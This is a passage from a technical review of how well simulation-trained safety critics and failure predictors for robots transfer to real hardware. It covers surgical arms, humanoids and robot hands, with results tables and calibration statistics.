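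While the policy learns a new task, SQRL updates the policy and its penalty weights but keeps the critic frozen, so falls can't correct the critic's errors about the new setting. The quadruped variant with more foot grip is the closest SQRL came to a real deployment, because it combined a frozen critic with changed dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method still worked, but they changed only one physical parameter in one simulator. On a real robot, the motors, sensors and floors all differ from the simulation at the same time.

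They also varied the risk threshold in the lava task. At 0.05 the walker took the detour, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. The threshold evidently lets a designer make the robot more or less cautious. In this test, they did not check whether the walker's actual chance of falling off the bridge was between 5% and 20%.

Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, tested a larger change. They trained three simple legged robots in one simulator, then moved them to another and added delays of 8 to 50 milliseconds. A simulated four-legged robot stayed in the same simulator but got weaker motors and a flight of low steps to climb. Each robot had a task policy, a protective policy meant only to keep it upright, and a learned safety estimator that chose between them. After the move, the task policies on the three simple robots lasted only 15% to 30% of a full episode, while the protective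 policies lasted 75% to 100%.

Yu and colleagues tuned the switching threshold in the new environment rather than in the training simulator, where the task policy worked so well that tuning would probably have left it in control all the time. They started with the protective policy always in control and relaxed the threshold after each safe trial until the robot fell. They then repeated the search for a second threshold, which determines when the task policy gets control back. This limits the search to two falls. A more thorough search found thresholds that gave better task scores, but it led to 7 to 10 failed trials on average.

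This procedure only requires the estimator to rank states correctly, because trials in the new environment set the threshold. But a single safe trial is weak evidence for a threshold, because a robot with a 20% chance of falling still passes four trials out of five on average.

### Recovery RL on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested a safety critic on the arm of a da Vinci surgical robot. The arm is driven by cables, so its movements are relatively imprecise. It had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles around the target. The critic and the policies worked from a small image from an overhead camera. They ran Recovery RL three times, along with a policy that had only a risk penalty and one with no safety measures.

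The Recovery RL paper reports that its method was about three times as efficient as the next best, where efficiency is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. A robot with 29 successes and 4 violations scores 6, and so does one with 59 successes and 9 violations. The score is therefore useful for comparing methods but does not give the chance of a collision per attempt.

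The pretraining data appears to have come from the real arm rather than a simulator, though the supplement isn't explicit about this. The failure signal came partly from a network that Thananjeyan and colleagues trained to detect contact from the arm's own readings, so the critic would have learned that network's mistakes too.

They then checked which policy was in control when violations happened. The table gives the share that happened under the recovery policy. Model-free recovery uses the trained network, and model-based recovery uses the planner.

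| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (simulated) | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images (simulated) | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block out of a group (simulated) | 95% | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle (simulated) | 55% | 27% |
| Obstacle avoidance (surgical robot) | 0% | not run |

In most of these simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the critic had detected the danger, and they suggest that such a critic could at least call a human for help. However, they count a late alarm as a recovery error. If the critic raises the alarm when a block is already toppling, even an ideal recovery policy may be unable to save it, and a human would also be too late. The percentages therefore don't distinguish violations caused by a slow critic from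 those caused by a weak recovery policy. Distinguishing them would require restarting the simulator at the moment of the switch and testing whether any controller could still have avoided the violation.

On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred. Each time, the critic's risk estimate for the proposed action was at or below the threshold of 0.05. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck.

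The safety Bellman equation shows how large the critic's errors may have been. An action with probability p of causing a collision at the next step has an exact value of at least 0.55p, because the discount factor was 0.55. An exact critic would stop every action with more than about a 9% chance of an immediate collision. Some of the collisions may have come from actions below that level, since an imprecise arm will sometimes hit things unexpectedly. But an accurate critic would probably have raised an alarm before at least some of the collisions. It is more likely that the critic made false-safe errors, even though its pretraining data apparently came from the same robot and it kept learning during the experiment.

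### Critics that went from simulation to hardware

In *SRL-VIC*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024) trained the Recovery RL design in simulation and moved it to a real arm with no further training. The arm had to push a peg through a maze by touch alone. It could not avoid contact, so a violation meant pushing too hard. Each action set the arm's direction of movement and its stiffness. The critic received the force and torque readings but not the arm's position, so that it could not memorise where the simulated walls stood.

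The pretraining data contained about 40,000 simulated transitions, including 185 violations. After training, the simulated arm finished the maze without a violation in all 100 tests. The real arm finished 4 out of 5 trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. Zhang and colleagues attributed the problem to differences in physical dynamics and to imprecise force sensing in the simulator. They retrained the system in simulation with noise added to the sensor readings, and the real arm then finished 6 out of 6 trials. It also handled piles of bolts in place of the simulated heavy balls, and walls in new positions. In a maze with a different shape, it never found the exit, but it did not push too hard.

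There were too few trials to show that the noise helped. If the two versions had been equally good, the single failure in eleven trials would have fallen among the first five 45% of the time. Six successes in a row are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 39%. For the 100 successes in simulation, that upper limit is 3%.

The critic presumably ran on the real arm, since it is designed to check every action and Zhang and colleagues credit the safety mechanism with coping with the new walls. But they do not report how often the recovery policy took over, or what the real arm did without the critic. In the one failed trial of the first five, the arm also did not finish the task, which could have been caused by an overcautious critic or by errors in the task policy.

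The settings also make it hard to interpret the critic's output as the probability of a violation. Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.65 and a risk threshold of 0.7. Under their equation, an action taken before any violation has a value of at most 0.65, so an exact critic would never trigger the recovery policy in time. The code may instead record a violation on the same step as the action that causes it. Even then, an exact critic would trigger recovery only if the action had at least a 14% chance of causing a violation immediately. At that minimum, a violation would also have to be certain on the next step if the action did not cause one immediately. The threshold may still have worked well as a tuned point for switching to the recovery policy, but it did not limit the chance of a violation to 70% or any other stated level.

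Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, also used a simulation-trained critic to make decisions on hardware. Their filter kept a soft robotic limb, whose dynamics are hard to model, inside a permitted region. The critic gives safer actions higher values, and the filter replaces any proposed action valued at or below a threshold with the highest-valued action. The value adds up the limb's expected clearance from the forbidden region and includes a large penalty for entering it, so it is not a probability.

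In theory, a value of zero separates safe states from doomed ones. Sue and colleagues recommend a higher threshold in practice because a trained network only approximates the true values. Even in a simulated car task, a parameter search settled on a threshold of 67.38, and every test episode with that setting was safe. The limb stayed in bounds, which shows that such a filter can work on hardware but not how accurate the network's values were.

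### Safety systems with no critic at run time

A safety system can transfer well without a learned critic. In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) trained a recovery policy in simulation for an arm that places objects on a shelf. Hand-written controllers do the task until a wrist sensor registers too much force. The recovery policy then frees the object and chooses which controller should continue. The researchers designed the force detector by hand, so the experiment tests the recovery policy and not a critic's judgement of risk.

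The researchers deliberately caused failures on the real arm by giving it a wrong position for the shelf. The arm had trained only on a box. It recovered in 5 out of 5 trials with the box, 5 out of 5 with a mustard bottle and 4 out of 5 with a can.

The recovery policy's success rate was higher on the real robot (93%) than in simulation, but this doesn't show that the real world was easier, because the experimenters chose the real failures. In simulation, the failures came from random errors in the robot's estimate of the box's position, and some left the box badly twisted in the gripper. The hand-written controllers succeeded in 50.8% of simulated shelf trials on their own and in 83.2% with the recovery policy, so the policy rescued about two thirds of the failures. The real test shows that a recovery policy can work on hardware, but not how often it will work in use.

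*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety critic only during training. The critic teaches a second network to correct dangerous actions, and only this correction network and the task policy run on the robot. The humanoid robot must keep every part of its body away from a person. It is allowed to fall over, and it learned to fall away from the person when pushed hard. In simulation, it kept clear of the person in 99.95% of walking trials and about 85% of trials with a push. A real Unitree G1 humanoid showed the same behaviour next to a stack of boxes, but Zhang and colleagues describe these demonstrations as qualitative and give no failure counts.

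They also compared the correction network with a filter that queries the critic directly at every step. In a simulated driving task, the network kept all episodes safe. The direct filter, which searched 1,025 sampled actions for an acceptable one, kept 96.9% safe. The difference is small, and both filters ran in the same simulator where the critic was trained.

### 4,800 goals with a robot hand

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger hardware test, with 13.3 hours of operation. A LEAP hand, which has 16 motorised joints, had to move an object between its fingers through a series of target poses without dropping it. All training took place in simulation. One version of the task policy received the object's pose from a motion-capture system, and the other received only images from a depth camera on the wrist.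 Each version ran with and without a safety filter, on four objects and at six wrist angles. All four configurations attempted the same sequences of goals, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

The filter is a network that takes the proposed action and adds a correction to it. During training, it earned a reward for every step that the object stayed in the hand:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{1 + w\, m_t}$$

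Here m is the average squared correction over the 16 joints, and w sets how much a correction reduces the reward. The reward is 1 with no correction and lower with a large one. A drop ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, so a correction that prevents a drop usually increases the total reward. The operator can change w on the finished robot. A high value keeps the hand close to the task policy, and zero lets the filter intervene freely. Chuang and colleagues used 0.5 for the main test. The critic used to train the filter does not run on the hand, which has no risk estimate or threshold.

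The table shows how many of 300 goals ended in a drop.

| Object | Motion capture, no filter | Motion capture, filter | Depth camera, no filter | Depth camera, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbulb | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rubber duck | 7 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Knife | 4 | 1 | 22 | 4 |
| Wineglass | 3 | 1 | 51 | 40 |
| All objects | 16 | 4 | 88 | 46 |

With motion capture, the filter cut drops by 75%, from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. If the filter had no effect and drops were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. With the depth camera, drops fell by almost half and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%.

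The wineglass is the exception. With the depth camera, wineglass drops decreased only from 51 to 40, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Chuang and colleagues found that the depth policy sometimes made large errors in estimating the pose of the real wineglass and knife, which did not happen in simulation. The policy's safety filter uses the same depth images, so misleading images can cause both to fail at once.

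The simulator was too pessimistic in one test and too optimistic in another. With motion capture and no filter, the simulated hand dropped the rubber duck on 9.1% of goals, while the real hand dropped it on 2.3%. The two test procedures differed slightly, but Chuang and colleagues note that real drops were, if anything, rarer. A critic that predicted the simulated drop rate perfectly would have overestimated the real risk about fourfold. With the depth camera and the wineglass, the simulated hand reached 84% of its goals and the real hand reached 50%. These figures describe whole policies, but they suggest that one correction factor for a critic's output would not suit both cases.

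**Critic-based filters did worse in simulation.** Chuang and colleagues also trained safety critics for the duck and compared them with their own filter on 1,024 simulated hands. Their filter cut the drop rate from 9.1% to 4.5%, while the share of goals reached fell only from 92.1% to 91.3%. Switching to a fallback policy when a critic predicted danger cut drops only to 8.2% and lowered the share of goals reached to 79.3%. A smoother method, which used the critic to move each action part of the way towards the fallback action, cut drops to 4.8% but reached only 82.0% of the goals.

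The simulation-to-reality gap cannot explain this, because the critics ran in the simulator they had trained in. The comparison covers only one object, and the critic-based methods were sensitive to their settings, so better tuning might have helped. But Chuang and colleagues suggest a more basic reason, which is that many drops are hard to anticipate. An object that seems firmly held can slip after a barely visible change in how a finger moves. If every grasp has the same small chance of a sudden slip, an exact critic gives every grasp the same low value, and no threshold can pick out the grasps that will slip. A filter that adjusts every action slightly may make all the grasps firmer without predicting which one will fail.

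The filter's effect depended on the task. When the researchers swung the whole arm around, the hand kept hold of the object in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. In longer tasks, such as picking up the duck and standing it upright, the filter made results worse. The duck ended upright in 3 of 10 trials with the filter and 7 of 10 without it. Picking things up was far outside what the filter and the policy were trained on.

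### Why fewer failures do not show that a critic is calibrated

A robot with a fixed threshold uses only whether the critic's output is above or below that threshold. Suppose one critic rates every acceptable action at 1% and every rejected one at 6%, while another rates the same actions at 4% and 90%. With a threshold of 5%, robots using them behave identically and fall equally often, although at most one of the critics can be calibrated.

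The number of failures also depends on how good the recovery policy is. Suppose the critic raises the alarm in a share h of the cases that would otherwise end in failure, and the recovery policy saves a share r of those. If the interventions cause no new failures, then

$$\text{failures with the system} = (1 - hr) \times \text{failures without it}$$

If the critic catches a fraction h of dangerous cases and the recovery policy saves a fraction r of those, a 75% reduction in failures means that hr = 0.75. The critic may have caught three quarters of the dangerous cases and the recovery policy saved them all, or the critic may have caught every case and the recovery policy saved three quarters. Recording which policy was in control, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did, helps to tell these apart. The share of remaining failures that happen during recovery is h(1 − r)/(1 − hr), which is zero in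 the first case and 100% in the second. However, h only measures how well the critic separates dangerous cases from safe ones, not whether actions rated at a 5% risk of failure fail 5% of the time.

A critic that cannot predict failures can still reduce them. If it stopped the robot on a random three quarters of attempts, and stopping was always safe, it would also cut drops from 16 to about 4. The robot would then reach few of its goals, so a fair test has to report task success as well. The LEAP hand's task success fell by only a few percentage points, which rules out random stopping at that rate. For SQRL, comparing results with and without the critic also cannot separate the effect of its penalty from the effect of its veto.

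A safety system that works well prevents the outcomes needed to check its critic's predictions. If a recovery policy takes over at a predicted risk of 30%, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so the outcome cannot confirm or refute that estimate. The actions that go ahead have predicted risks below the threshold, so they cannot be used to check the critic's high estimates. They are also a poor test of its low estimates, because the safety system may step in a moment later and prevent a fall that the task policy would have caused.

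Researchers could avoid this problem by recording the critic's estimate at every step without letting it intervene, then comparing those estimates with what happened. That is too dangerous for a humanoid beside a person, but a robot hand can drop a rubber duck many times without harm. In the half of their hardware test that ran without a filter, Chuang and colleagues recorded 104 drops in 2,400 goals. Logging a critic's estimates during those runs would have measured its calibration on hardware directly, without causing any more drops.

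## How large is the error on real hardware?

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, which would compare a simulation-trained safety critic's predicted failure probabilities with how often the real robot fails. The closest measurement comes from a humanoid robot. Its critic rated almost none of the states that led to a loss of balance as safe in simulation, but about a fifth of such states as safe on the real robot. A few other hardware studies report part of what a calibration test needs, such as false alarms or warning time. One benchmark also compares how often whole policies break safety rules in simulation and on a real arm.

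### How to measure it

Researchers' basic tool is a reliability table, which groups episodes by predicted risk and compares the predicted number of failures in each group with the number that occurred. In the invented example below, a robot takes 350 walks. The critic logs one risk estimate at the start of each walk and never intervenes.

| Predicted risk | Walks | Expected falls | Actual falls | Observed rate | 95% interval |
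|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 17 | 8.5% | 5.4% to 13.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 19 | 19% | 12.5% to 27.8% |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 18 | 36% | 24.1% to 49.9% |

The table uses Wilson intervals, which give the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well and remain usable when failures are few. In the 2% group, the robot fell more than four times as often as the critic predicted. If the true risk were 2%, a result this bad would occur less than once in a million such tests. In the 30% group, the interval includes the prediction, so those 50 walks give no clear evidence of an error. The expected calibration error for the whole table is 0.071.

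The table counts walks rather than control steps because a 50-step walk gives 50 estimates but only one outcome. Treating every step as a separate test would make the intervals far too narrow. If the critic discounts later failures, the outcomes need the same discount. With γ = 0.95, a fall after 20 steps would count as 0.36 instead of 1.

The Brier score is less informative here than it may seem. For a group with predicted risk p and observed failure rate f, it splits into two terms:

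$$\text{Brier} = (p - f)^2 + f(1 - f)$$

Only the first term measures miscalibration. The second reflects how unpredictable the outcomes are within the group. For the 2% group, the terms are 0.004 and 0.078. Correctly predicting 8.5% would therefore have removed a fourfold error but only lowered the score from 0.082 to 0.078. When failures are rare, a critic can seriously underestimate risk and still get a good Brier score.

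For a robot that uses a risk threshold, the false-safe rate matters more. Researchers estimate it by counting failures among the cases the critic rated as safe, then dividing by either the number of cases rated safe or the total number of failures. With a threshold of 5%, the robot in the example would accept the 200 walks in the 2% group, and 17 of those (8.5%) ended in a fall. The critic therefore missed 17 of the 54 falls in the whole example, or 31%. Both rates are correct, so a paper that reports a "false-safe rate" has to state which total it uses.

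*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* uses the share of missed failures as its primary safety statistic and chooses the threshold on separate validation data. Engineers could test transfer the same way, by choosing a threshold at which the critic misses, say, 5% of failures in simulation, then measuring the share it misses on the real robot at that threshold.

A critic also has to raise the alarm early enough for a recovery policy to act. An alarm 20 milliseconds before a fall counts as a correct prediction but comes too late to use. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) require at least 0.2 seconds of warning from their fall predictor for Digit, a two-legged robot about 1.6 metres tall.

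### Why hardware figures are scarce

Real failures are rare, and a run without a failure gives little information. If a robot fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 60, that is 4.6%. At 95% confidence, sixty failure-free runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 5%. The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 failure-free runs to show that the rate is below 1% and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At two minutes per run, 3,000 runs would take 100 hours. A reliability table needs run counts like these in its lowest-risk groups, which contain the actions the robot will actually take.

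The shortage can also stop researchers from calibrating an alarm at all. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts failures of policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its real-robot data left only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration, too few to certify an early-detection target and a false-alarm limit together, so the paper analysed these guarantees only on the LIBERO-X benchmark.

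Experimenters can provoke failures to get more data, but this changes what the results mean. Suppose a detector catches a share β of failures and raises a false alarm in a share α of safe runs. If a share π of all runs would fail, the proportion of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\beta\pi}{\beta\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With β = 90% and α = 5%, about 95% of alarms are correct in a test where half the runs fail. In ordinary use, where perhaps 2% of runs fail, only 27% of alarms are correct. Provoked failures can also distort a reliability table. If experimenters push the robot during half of its walks, more walks end in a fall than the critic could have predicted at the start, before it could sense any push.

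When the safety system is active, it censors the outcomes of the runs it interrupts, so the failure rate without it could fall anywhere in a wide range. Suppose a recovery policy takes over in 20 of 100 runs, and 3 of the other 80 end in failure. Without the recovery policy, the robot would have failed in 3 to 23 of the runs. Suppose also that the critic gave each interrupted run a 30% chance of failure. If it were well calibrated, about 6 of those 20 runs would have failed, but the data are consistent with any number from 0 to 20.

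Prabhakaran and colleagues pushed a real, standing Digit robot from behind with a pole. Their predictor raised an alarm for four of eight sudden pushes and three of six gradual ones, and each alarm triggered a recovery controller. They could not measure the false-alarm rate because nobody knows whether the robot would have fallen in those seven cases without the recovery controller. The predictor estimated an average of 1.04 seconds until the fall, but the true time is unknown for the same reason. In simulation, where they could repeat the same push without recovery, the average estimate was 1.14 seconds and the true average was 1.17. The similar estimates on hardware and in simulation show that the predictor behaved consistently, but they don't show that it was accurate on the real robot.

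Some researchers acknowledge that evidence about transfer to real robots is missing. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot decline to act when its options look unsafe. The method has not been validated on hardware, and the paper calls the transfer of its simulation-derived force thresholds to real robots the central open question. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), lists evidence about the transfer of safety from simulation to reality among the directions for future research.

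### A humanoid's critic on recorded data

*λ-Reachability*, by Chen and colleagues, comes closest to measuring this error directly. They trained safety critics for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, then applied them without further training to recordings of the real robot. The critics did not control the robot, so the recordings show what happened without their intervention. The experimenters pushed the robot in the balance task and threw balls at it in the collision task, where a motion-capture system tracked both the robot and the ball.

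These critics predict a margin, so their output V estimates the worst value the safety signal will reach, where a value above zero is a violation. In the real balance task, the signal depends on how far the robot's body tilts. It is −1 when upright, 0 at 45 degrees, and positive beyond that.

Chen and colleagues measured three things. *Temporal recall* is the share of the available warning time that the critic provides:

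$$r_{\text{temp}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(0,\; t_{\text{unsafe}} - \hat t_{\text{unsafe}})}{t_{\text{unsafe}} - t_0}\right]$$

Here t₀ is the start of the recording, t_unsafe is when the violation occurs, and t̂_unsafe is when the critic first predicts a violation. If the robot passes 45 degrees one second after the start and the critic first predicts a violation at 0.2 seconds, the recall is 80%. *Value error* is the average squared difference between V and the worst signal that followed. The false-safe rate is the share of states heading for a violation, or already in one, that the critic rates as safe.

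The baselines are a critic trained with the standard one-step discounted equation and a "supervised" network trained directly on the worst signal that followed each state. The supervised network needs complete recordings, so Chen and colleagues treat it as an ideal reference, not a practical method. Each cell in the table gives the simulation result, then the hardware result.

| Task | Method | Temporal recall | Value error | False-safe rate |
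|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | λ-Reachability | 99.98% → 80.9% | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.2% → 20.3% |
| Balance | One-step | 22.1% → 62.1% | 1.04 → 0.44 | 49.3% → 45.2% |
| Balance | Supervised | 99.99% → 84.4% | 0.05 → 0.27 | 0.1% → 19.9% |
| Collision | λ-Reachability | 99.4% → 73.6% | 0.13 → 0.48 | 6.1% → 30.5% |
| Collision | One-step | 22.6% → 13.5% | 0.18 → 0.75 | 60.5% → 72.2% |
| Collision | Supervised | 99.7% → 79.6% | 0.14 → 0.48 | 2.1% → 23.2% |

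On hardware, the λ-Reachability critic rated 20% to 31% of the dangerous states as safe. In the balance task, a value error of 0.19 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.44 in the safety signal. That is roughly 20 degrees in the worst future tilt, a large error given the 45-degree limit.

If a warning comes 20% of the way from the push to the violation, the critic has rated all the earlier states as safe, which alone could produce a false-safe rate of nearly 20%. The false-safe rate therefore does not mean that the critic missed a fifth of the falls, and it may mostly describe the same delay as the recall. Chen and colleagues do not report how many violations came with no warning. They give recall as a share of the available time, so whether the real robot had enough time to recover depends on how quickly it fell. With half a second between push and violation, a recall of 81% would leave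 0.4 seconds to recover.

Neither measure penalises false alarms. A critic that always predicted danger would have a recall of 100% and a false-safe rate of zero. The value error would partly reveal this problem, because such a critic would estimate the margin badly in safe states. But the hardware results include no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from them how often the critic would have stopped a robot that was in no danger.

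The difference between the simulated and real results also can't be attributed to the hardware alone, because the setups differed in other ways. The simulated robot had 37 joints and the real one had 29. They ran different policies, and the critics for the real robot received five recent sensor readings instead of one and trained for 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. The safety signals differed too. In the simulated balance task, the signal also included the height of the body. In the real collision task, a ball within 30 centimetres counted as contact because the robot could not sense contact itself. The one-step critic's balance results were better on the real robot, which a harder environment alone wouldn't explain.

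The supervised network learned from the true simulated outcomes and made almost no false-safe errors in the simulated balance task, but on hardware its false-safe rate was about 20%, nearly the same as for λ-Reachability. A better way of learning from simulated data would therefore probably not have removed most of the error. The remaining causes include different dynamics, noisy sensors and anything else the simulated data left out.

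The ranking of critics also changed in the balance task. In λ-Reachability, the λ setting determines how many recorded steps the method looks ahead during training. In simulation, λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 were both nearly perfect, while λ = 0.5 had a false-safe rate of 32%. On the real robot, λ = 0.5 had the best recall (84.3%) and the lowest false-safe rate (18.8%) of the four settings tested. Chen and colleagues suggest that looking far ahead relies on a predictable future, which is rare with noisy real sensors. However, the differences are small, and recall varied by 5 to 12 percentage points around these averages. Chen and colleagues do not state the number of hardware trials, so readers cannot calculate proper confidence intervals for the results.

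### Other failure predictors on real robots

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies a different prediction for the same model of robot. Cutting the power would make a humanoid collapse, so an emergency stop has to hand control to a recovery policy that brings it to a stable standing pose. The monitor is a safety critic that estimates the chance that the recovery policy would succeed from the robot's current state.

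They recorded the real robot picking up and delivering an object, using an augmented-reality headset to place virtual obstacles around it. They then ran the emergency stop in a simulator started from the recorded states. On five recordings kept out of training, the monitor correctly classified 94.1% of the states from which stopping would fail and 70.0% of those from which it would succeed, so its false-safe rate was 5.9% and its false-alarm rate was 30%.

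The test used states recorded on hardware but simulated the stops, so it covers real movements and sensor readings but not the real dynamics of a stop. If the simulator is wrong about how a stopping robot tips over, the training and test labels contain the same error. The five recordings contain thousands of states, but consecutive states are similar, so the recordings are closer to five independent tests than to thousands.

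A test in simulation alone suggests how much the dynamics could matter. Sun and colleagues varied one physical property at a time without retraining the monitor. Changing the joint damping or the strength of the motor control barely affected its accuracy, but raising the floor friction increased the false-safe rate from 11.2% to 25.3%. A robot that stops abruptly normally sheds some of its motion by slipping slightly. On a floor with more grip, its feet stay in place and the body tips over them, a kind of failure that was rare in the training data.

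Their threshold test, also in simulation, allows a rough calibration check. Lowering the threshold on the monitor's output from 0.57 to 0.47 raised the share of unsafe states it caught from 81.5% to 99.4%, but reduced the share of safe states it accepted from 98.9% to 62.1%. So about 18% of unsafe states and 37% of safe ones had outputs between those values. If the output is an estimated probability that stopping will fail, about half of the states in this range should be unsafe. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe states in the test, the actual share is about a third. The monitor therefore overestimated risk in this range, in the same simulator where it trained, and its output works better as a score for setting a threshold than as a probability.

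*Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation-trained failure predictor on a real arm fitting a wrench onto a nut. The predictor estimates the chance of success from recent positions of the wrench and nut. If the estimate is too low, the arm lifts the wrench and tries again. A failure here is only a failed insertion, so the predictor resembles a safety critic but guards against little physical danger.

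Across three sizes of nut, the arm failed in 11 of 150 trials without the predictor and in 2 of 150 with it. The predictor triggered a retry in about 12 of the 148 successful trials, which is close to the number of failures expected without retries. An accurate predictor could produce this result, but so could one that interrupted some good attempts and missed some bad ones, because we can't observe how an attempt would have ended once a retry replaces it. Liu and colleagues report no precision, recall or calibration for the predictor on the real arm.

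The real controller ran at a different frequency from the simulated one, and the same movement took about half as many time steps. So a version of the predictor that used the current time step and forecast success within the next 30 steps did not transfer directly. The same could happen to any safety critic with a discount factor, since γ applies per step. If a control step lasts twice as long on the real robot, the same γ covers twice as many seconds.

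*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a fall predictor for the G1 on 65,536 simulated sequences and reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% alongside its real-world tests. How good that is depends on whether the rate is per decision or per walk. At 50 decisions per second, a rate of 0.1% per decision would mean an unnecessary protective fall every 20 seconds on average, whereas 0.1% per walk would be excellent. The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure missed falls, and the training method favours few alarms because it labels only the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling. It labels the first two thirds of each falling sequence as safe, including wobbles from which the robot could still recover.

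Evidence about reward critics is even less direct, but *SLowRL* (2026) reports that a critic trained in simulation and then left unchanged gave "deceptive advantage estimates" during training on a real robot.

### Violation rates in simulation and on a real arm

If a critic learned its simulator perfectly, its average prediction for a task would equal the simulated failure rate. Comparing that rate with the real failure rate therefore gives an indirect estimate of how wrong such a critic would be on a real robot. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for whole policies, without a safety critic.

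The experiments tested three large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements: π0.5, π0 and GR00T N1.6. In the clutter task, a Franka arm had to pick an object out of cluttered tableware without dropping or knocking over anything. In the drawer task, it had to open a drawer and clear its path without toppling or dropping anything. Each policy attempted both tasks in a familiar scene and in a changed one, where the target object looked different or the objects were in new places. Each of the 12 resulting settings had 30 attempts in simulation and 30 on the real arm.

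Task success in simulation correlated strongly with task success on the real arm, at 0.91 across the 12 settings. The correlation for succeeding without a violation was 0.88, and simulation ranked the three policies correctly on this measure in every case. The correlation for the violation rate was only 0.09. The table shows how many of 30 attempts had a safety violation, first in simulation and then on the real arm.

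| Setting | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar scene | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Clutter, changed scene | 0 → 17 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 16 |
| Drawer, familiar scene | 6 → 4 | 9 → 4 | 12 → 21 |
| Drawer, changed scene | 4 → 19 | 6 → 14 | 9 → 4 |

Overall, 13% of simulated attempts and 34% of real ones included a violation. Nearly all of the difference comes from the changed scenes, where the rate was 11% in simulation and 50% on the real arm. In the familiar scenes, the rates were 15% and 18%. In the changed drawer scene, however, GR00T N1.6 had more violations in simulation than on the real arm.

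The rate of success without a violation can be similar in simulation and reality even when violation rates differ, because a run can fall short by failing the task, committing a violation, or both. In the changed clutter scene, GR00T N1.6 rarely succeeded safely in simulation and almost never did in reality. In simulation it failed because it didn't finish the task, but on the real arm it often knocked things over as well. A measure that combines success and safety counts both outcomes as failures, but a safety critic has to distinguish them.

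The clutter task would be a particularly bad place to train a critic. None of the policies that Peng and colleagues tested violated its safety rules in simulation, even in the much larger set of simulated attempts outside this comparison, but the real arm had violations in 57 of 180 attempts. A critic trained only on the simulated attempts would get a failure signal of 0 on every transition, and with γ below 1 the safety Bellman equation would then give Q = 0 everywhere. Engineers could add failures to the training data by deliberately causing accidents in simulation, but they would still have to guess which accidents the real arm will have.

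Some of the gap may come from the measurement. Peng and colleagues matched the real scenes to the simulated ones only approximately, and used only one physical scene per task. A program checked the simulated attempts for violations, while a human operator judged the real ones, perhaps more strictly. Only a very large difference in judgement would turn 0 violations into 57, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

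For someone testing a critic, the difference between familiar and changed scenes matters more than the overall correlation. Engineers who made a reliability table only in the familiar scenes would have seen average violation rates close to the simulated ones, and might reasonably have trusted the simulator. Recolouring the target or moving a few objects made the real violation rate more than four times the simulated one.

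## Does training the critic to overestimate risk help?

A simulation-trained critic that rates too many dangerous situations as safe can be trained to overestimate risk instead. This reduces failures in simulation, but it may not correct for the simulator's own errors. The standard training method makes a critic cautious about actions that are rare in its data, and a simulator can produce plenty of data about an action while getting its consequences wrong. Other methods vary the simulator's physics and add caution where the outcomes differ. One of them kept two real robots within their safety limits, although that experiment tested whole policies and did not measure a critic's calibration.

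### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, started from conservative Q-learning, a technique for reward critics that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). To offset reward critics' tendency to overestimate, conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions the current policy prefers and raises them for actions in the data. A safety critic needs the opposite correction, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reversed the sign:

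$$\min_Q \;\; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big]$$

Here π is the current policy, and π_b is the policy or mixture of policies that filled the replay buffer. The squared term is ordinary training on the safety Bellman equation. The other term, weighted by α, pushes the network's risk estimates higher for actions the current policy proposes than for actions in the buffer. If a walking robot's policy starts choosing long strides that are rare in the buffer, this term raises their estimated risk.

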